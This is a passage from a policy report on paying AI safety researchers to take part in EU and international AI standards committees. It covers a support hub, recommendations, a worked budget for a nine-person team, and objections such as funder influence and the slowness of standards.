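Galvagna's hub would explain the process, train newcomers, provide technical advice and employ people to represent civil society views continuously. Parts of it already exist. ETUC runs the newsletter and shares documents with trade unionists, and Mary Towers of Britain's Trades Union Congress told Galvagna that this lets her contribute when she has time. ETUC also reported that the French standards body AFNOR is developing training for current and future JTC 21 members with money from EISMEA, the EU agency that manages the operating grants.

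For AI safety, a hub may be the best value of the three. A researcher who can't attend weekly meetings could spend two hours on a question about sample sizes, and the hub's staff could turn the answer into a comment. Because working drafts are confidential, the staff would have to ask specific questions or use workshops like the one JTC 21's inclusiveness group held in April 2025. The staff would also need to sit on the committee themselves, so a hub would supplement paid experts, not replace them.

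ANEC invites people with an interest in AI to join its Digital Society working group, which briefs the experts who represent consumers in JTC 21. A safety researcher could already contribute there without a grant on issues that also matter to consumers.

#### The January 2025 recommendations

ECOS's *Mapping, analysis and recommendations for greater civil society inclusion in standardisation* (2025), written for the Commission's High-Level Forum on European Standardisation, makes five recommendations about international work:

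- Make national committees more inclusive, for instance by setting up national funding schemes.
- Help Annex III organisations obtain liaison status in ISO and IEC.
- Write guidance on when CEN and CENELEC may pass a requested standard to ISO or IEC.
- Promote the European model of participation abroad.
- Study participation in digital standards separately.

National funding would help AI safety organisations most, because it needn't depend on the Annex III categories and because SaferAI already works through national delegations. Support now varies widely between national standards bodies. According to ECOS, 57% give small firms and societal groups permanent places in their governing or advisory bodies, while 27% have no such arrangement. The recommendation on liaisons would help only the Annex III organisations. CEN, CENELEC and the funded organisations all worked on the text, so they will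 probably accept it, but it commits no money.

#### Government institutes and the Commission's requests

Public evaluation institutes could send their own staff, who already have salaries and experience testing models. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares three international groupings they could work through: the countries that signed the Seoul Declaration on AI safety in 2024, a group built around the United States and China, and the wide membership of SC 42. It rates the Seoul group high on expertise and speed but low on legitimacy. That group might therefore be a good place to draft a testing method, which SC 42 could then revise and adopt.

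Institute staff wouldn't need a grant, but they answer to their governments, so they would strengthen a committee's technical knowledge more than its independence.

The Commission could also use its standardisation requests to require independent expertise in AI safety. Its draft request on AI required CEN and CENELEC to include human rights expertise and civil society, according to CEPS's *With the AI Act, we need to mind the standards gap* (2023). Galvagna adds that they would have to provide evidence of this in their final report. A future request on general-purpose models could set the same requirements for AI safety expertise. This would work better if the Commission also reserved part of its grant to CEN and CENELEC to pay for those experts.

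### A worked budget

The annual cost of an expert can be estimated as:

*Annual cost = days × day rate + meetings × travel + fees + share of coordination*

The estimates below rest on these assumptions:

- **Days.** Philippe Saint-Aubin, who represented ETUC, told Galvagna that each standard takes two to ten hours a month. An expert who follows three standards at ten hours a month needs 45 eight-hour days a year. Two four-day plenaries bring this to 53.
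- **Day rate.** StandICT's third edition allowed up to 450 euros.
- **Travel.** StandICT paid up to 3,000 euros for taking part in an event. Four days' work at 450 euros leaves 1,200 euros for travel and registration. Trips to SC 42 meetings cost an assumed 3,000 euros.
- **Fees.** An assumed 1,000 euros a year for membership of a national standards body, since fees vary by country.
- **Coordination.** ETUC has 3.6 staff for about 14 to 17 experts, or roughly a quarter of a post for each expert. A post costs 133,000 euros, as at ECOS in 2024.

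The team in the table has nine people. Three specialists work half-time, or 110 days a year each, on risk management, evaluation methods and trustworthiness. Six others work 53 days a year each in the national committees of Germany, France, Italy, Spain, Poland and the Netherlands. All nine attend both JTC 21 plenaries, and two of the specialists also attend two SC 42 meetings a year.

| Cost in euros | One part-time expert | Team of nine |
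|---|---|---|
| Time | 53 × 450 = 23,850 | 648 × 450 = 291,600 |
| Travel | 2 × 1,200 = 2,400 | 18 × 1,200 + 4 × 3,000 = 33,600 |
| Fees | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Coordination | 0.25 × 133,000 = 33,250 | 2.25 × 133,000 = 299,250 |
| **One year** | **60,500** | **633,450** |
| **Three years** | **181,500** | **1,900,350** |

The team's 648 days amount to about three full-time posts, the number ANEC estimated an organisation would need to follow the AI Act standards. Even so, the team couldn't cover everything, since JTC 21 had 35 standards under development in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité. Hallensleben (2025), who chaired the committee, put the number of experts at about 200 in JTC 21 and more than 1,000 at national level.

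The six countries have about 69% of the EEA's population. If the team persuaded all six national bodies, those bodies could block a requested standard under CEN's rules, but they would need ten more to pass one against opposition. One expert in each national committee is unlikely to achieve either alone, so the team would still need allies among consumer groups, universities and companies.

#### How sensitive the estimate is

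Coordination costs slightly more than the experts' time, but this estimate may be too high because ETUC's staff also sit on committees and ECOS's cost per post includes outside experts. With one coordinator instead of 2.25, the team would cost about 467,000 euros a year. An expert who already works for a university and needs no coordinator would cost 27,250 euros a year. StandICT's limit of 50,000 euros per person would pay for less than two years of that.

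The day rate of 450 euros is probably too low for the people a safety team would most want. A full year of 220 days brings in 99,000 euros, far less than leading AI companies pay experienced researchers. Doubling the rate would raise the three-year total to about 2.8 million euros. Paying everyone what the AI Standards Lab offered its analysts would reduce it to about 1.4 million, at an exchange rate of $1.15 to the euro. Analysts at that rate can prepare comments, but they may lack the experience to defend those comments against a company's senior engineer.

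National fees matter much less, since even at 5,000 euros each they would add only 36,000 euros a year. Delay is a larger risk because each extra year would cost another 633,000 euros. JTC 21's timetable has often slipped, so a funder should keep enough money in reserve for a fourth year.

#### Comparison with existing money

The team would cost about 11% of the 5.8 million euros a year that the EU offers the four Annex III organisations for all their standards work. Over three years, it would cost more than three times what StandICT's third edition probably spent on AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 grants to SaferAI and the AI Standards Lab come to about 556,000 euros, so they wouldn't pay for one year of the team even if both groups worked only on standards and claimed every matching pledge.

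These are small sums by the standards of AI funding. The whole three-year team would cost about a tenth of the $22.7 million that Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI in October 2026. One part-time expert for three years would cost slightly more than Open Philanthropy's $200,000 grant to the AI Standards Lab. A large foundation could easily afford the team, so the harder question is whether it should pay for one.

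### Objections to funding safety experts

#### Safety experts have no constituency

Like StandICT's fellows, AI safety researchers do not represent a constituency. This matters little for most of the work, since a proposal about sample sizes is right or wrong regardless of who makes it. Outsiders can also improve a standard by noticing what others miss. Ansgar Koene chaired a group on algorithmic bias at IEEE, an engineers' association that also writes standards. He told Galvagna that participants without a computer science background had prompted an annex on cultural differences.

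The objection has no good answer when a committee has to decide how much risk the public should bear. In that case, a safety expert can at most explain how likely an accident is and leave the decision to people who are accountable to the public.

#### Standards are too slow for frontier models

Galvagna's interviewees said standards take two to five years to write, and closer to five in new areas such as AI. AI companies may replace their leading model several times in that period. A standard that listed particular attacks or benchmarks would be out of date by the time the Commission cited it.

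Some good practices change much more slowly. Evaluators will still need to report the number of attempts, and companies will still need to set their criteria before they see the results. A standard could contain these rules and leave lists of attacks to a code of practice or a guide that takes only weeks to revise. The Future of Life Institute's *Standard Setting*, an online guide to the AI Act, notes that independent guidance may appear earlier than standards but gives no presumption of conformity. The fastest documents will therefore lack the legal effect that makes standards worth influencing. Nobody has yet found a good way round this for thresholds on dangerous capabilities, which may need to change every few months.

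#### Committees should not settle disputes about values

Members of JTC 21 largely agree with this objection. Koene told Galvagna that experts "dance around" terms such as "appropriate level of accuracy" because they feel they have no right to define them. David Filip, who convened an ISO group on trustworthiness, said a committee could work out how to reduce deaths from machinery, but not how much loss of privacy is acceptable to prevent an injury. James Davenport pointed out that no British or EU law specifies whether hiring software should shortlist equal numbers of men and women or reflect the proportions among applicants, yet a programmer has to choose.

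If the committee avoids the question, the provider decides, and it has the most to gain from a lenient answer. Safety experts could reduce this problem by asking for clauses that require providers to explain their criteria, publish them where possible and consult the people at risk. JTC 21 is willing to write procedural requirements like these.

No procedure can determine the right answer, though, so Galvagna recommended a benchmarking institute to set thresholds and measure risks to fundamental rights, along with common specifications written by the Commission. Those decisions belong with lawmakers or a public body, and a funder who hopes a safety expert will settle them inside JTC 21 is likely to be disappointed.

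#### Philanthropic funders would gain influence

Reliance on a few donors is already a reasonable concern. Jaan Tallinn, an early Anthropic investor, funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants to SaferAI and the AI Standards Lab. Coefficient Giving is a major funder of AI safety work generally. If these two donors funded most independent safety experts, a committee could hear the same priorities from several people who appear to be independent of one another.

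Funders can deal with part of this by publishing their grants, committing money for several years and having no say over the text. The fund's matching pledges also encourage recipients to find other donors. A pooled fund like the European AI & Society Fund would be better still, particularly if its board included consumer and rights organisations.

Donors who worry about AI systems escaping human control will tend to hire people who share that worry, and those people may spend little time on discrimination by AI recruitment tools. Disclosure would reveal this shared outlook but would not change it. Public money would broaden the range of views, but the Commission has priorities of its own. The best available safeguard is several funders who disagree with each other, and AI safety doesn't yet have enough of them in Europe.

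#### The money might do more good elsewhere

Experience in committees partly supports this objection. Saint-Aubin found that ETUC's comments on one 60-page standard led to a single footnote. Chiara Giovannini of ANEC recalled that six years of contributions changed one line of another standard. Filip replied that even industry experts are lucky to see one to three lines of their own in the final text, so a small visible result doesn't prove the work was wasted. A requirement for a large enough test could take only one line and still matter more than ten pages of definitions.

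A public authority can sometimes achieve what an expert on a standards committee can't. Giovannini helped write a standard that specified the colour contrast of lift buttons. Manufacturers chose a level that was too low for people with poor sight, but the Commission refused to cite the standard because it failed to meet accessibility requirements. A foundation might therefore get more for its money by helping the Commission check standards or by campaigning for clearer rules in legislation.

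Common specifications would go further, because the Commission would write the rules itself and could consult more widely. Galvagna points out that the public could comment on drafts through the Commission's website, although the national officials who vote on them usually come from trade and economy ministries. As of February 2026, the Commission had no plans to adopt common specifications. If that changed, it would need people who can turn a legal requirement into a test, and experts with committee experience would be among the few who could help.

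The objection is strongest for the current high-risk standards. By the time a new team was hired and trained, the working groups would probably have settled most of the drafts, so the team could influence only late comments and later revisions. Spending on the revision of the standardisation Regulation might achieve more in the next year.

The case for paying experts is stronger where the text of a standard can still change, as in SC 42's work on model safety and any future standards for general-purpose models. A funder could start with the three specialists, who would cost about 270,000 euros a year, including their share of travel, fees and coordination, and add the six national experts only if the Commission requests standards for general-purpose models.
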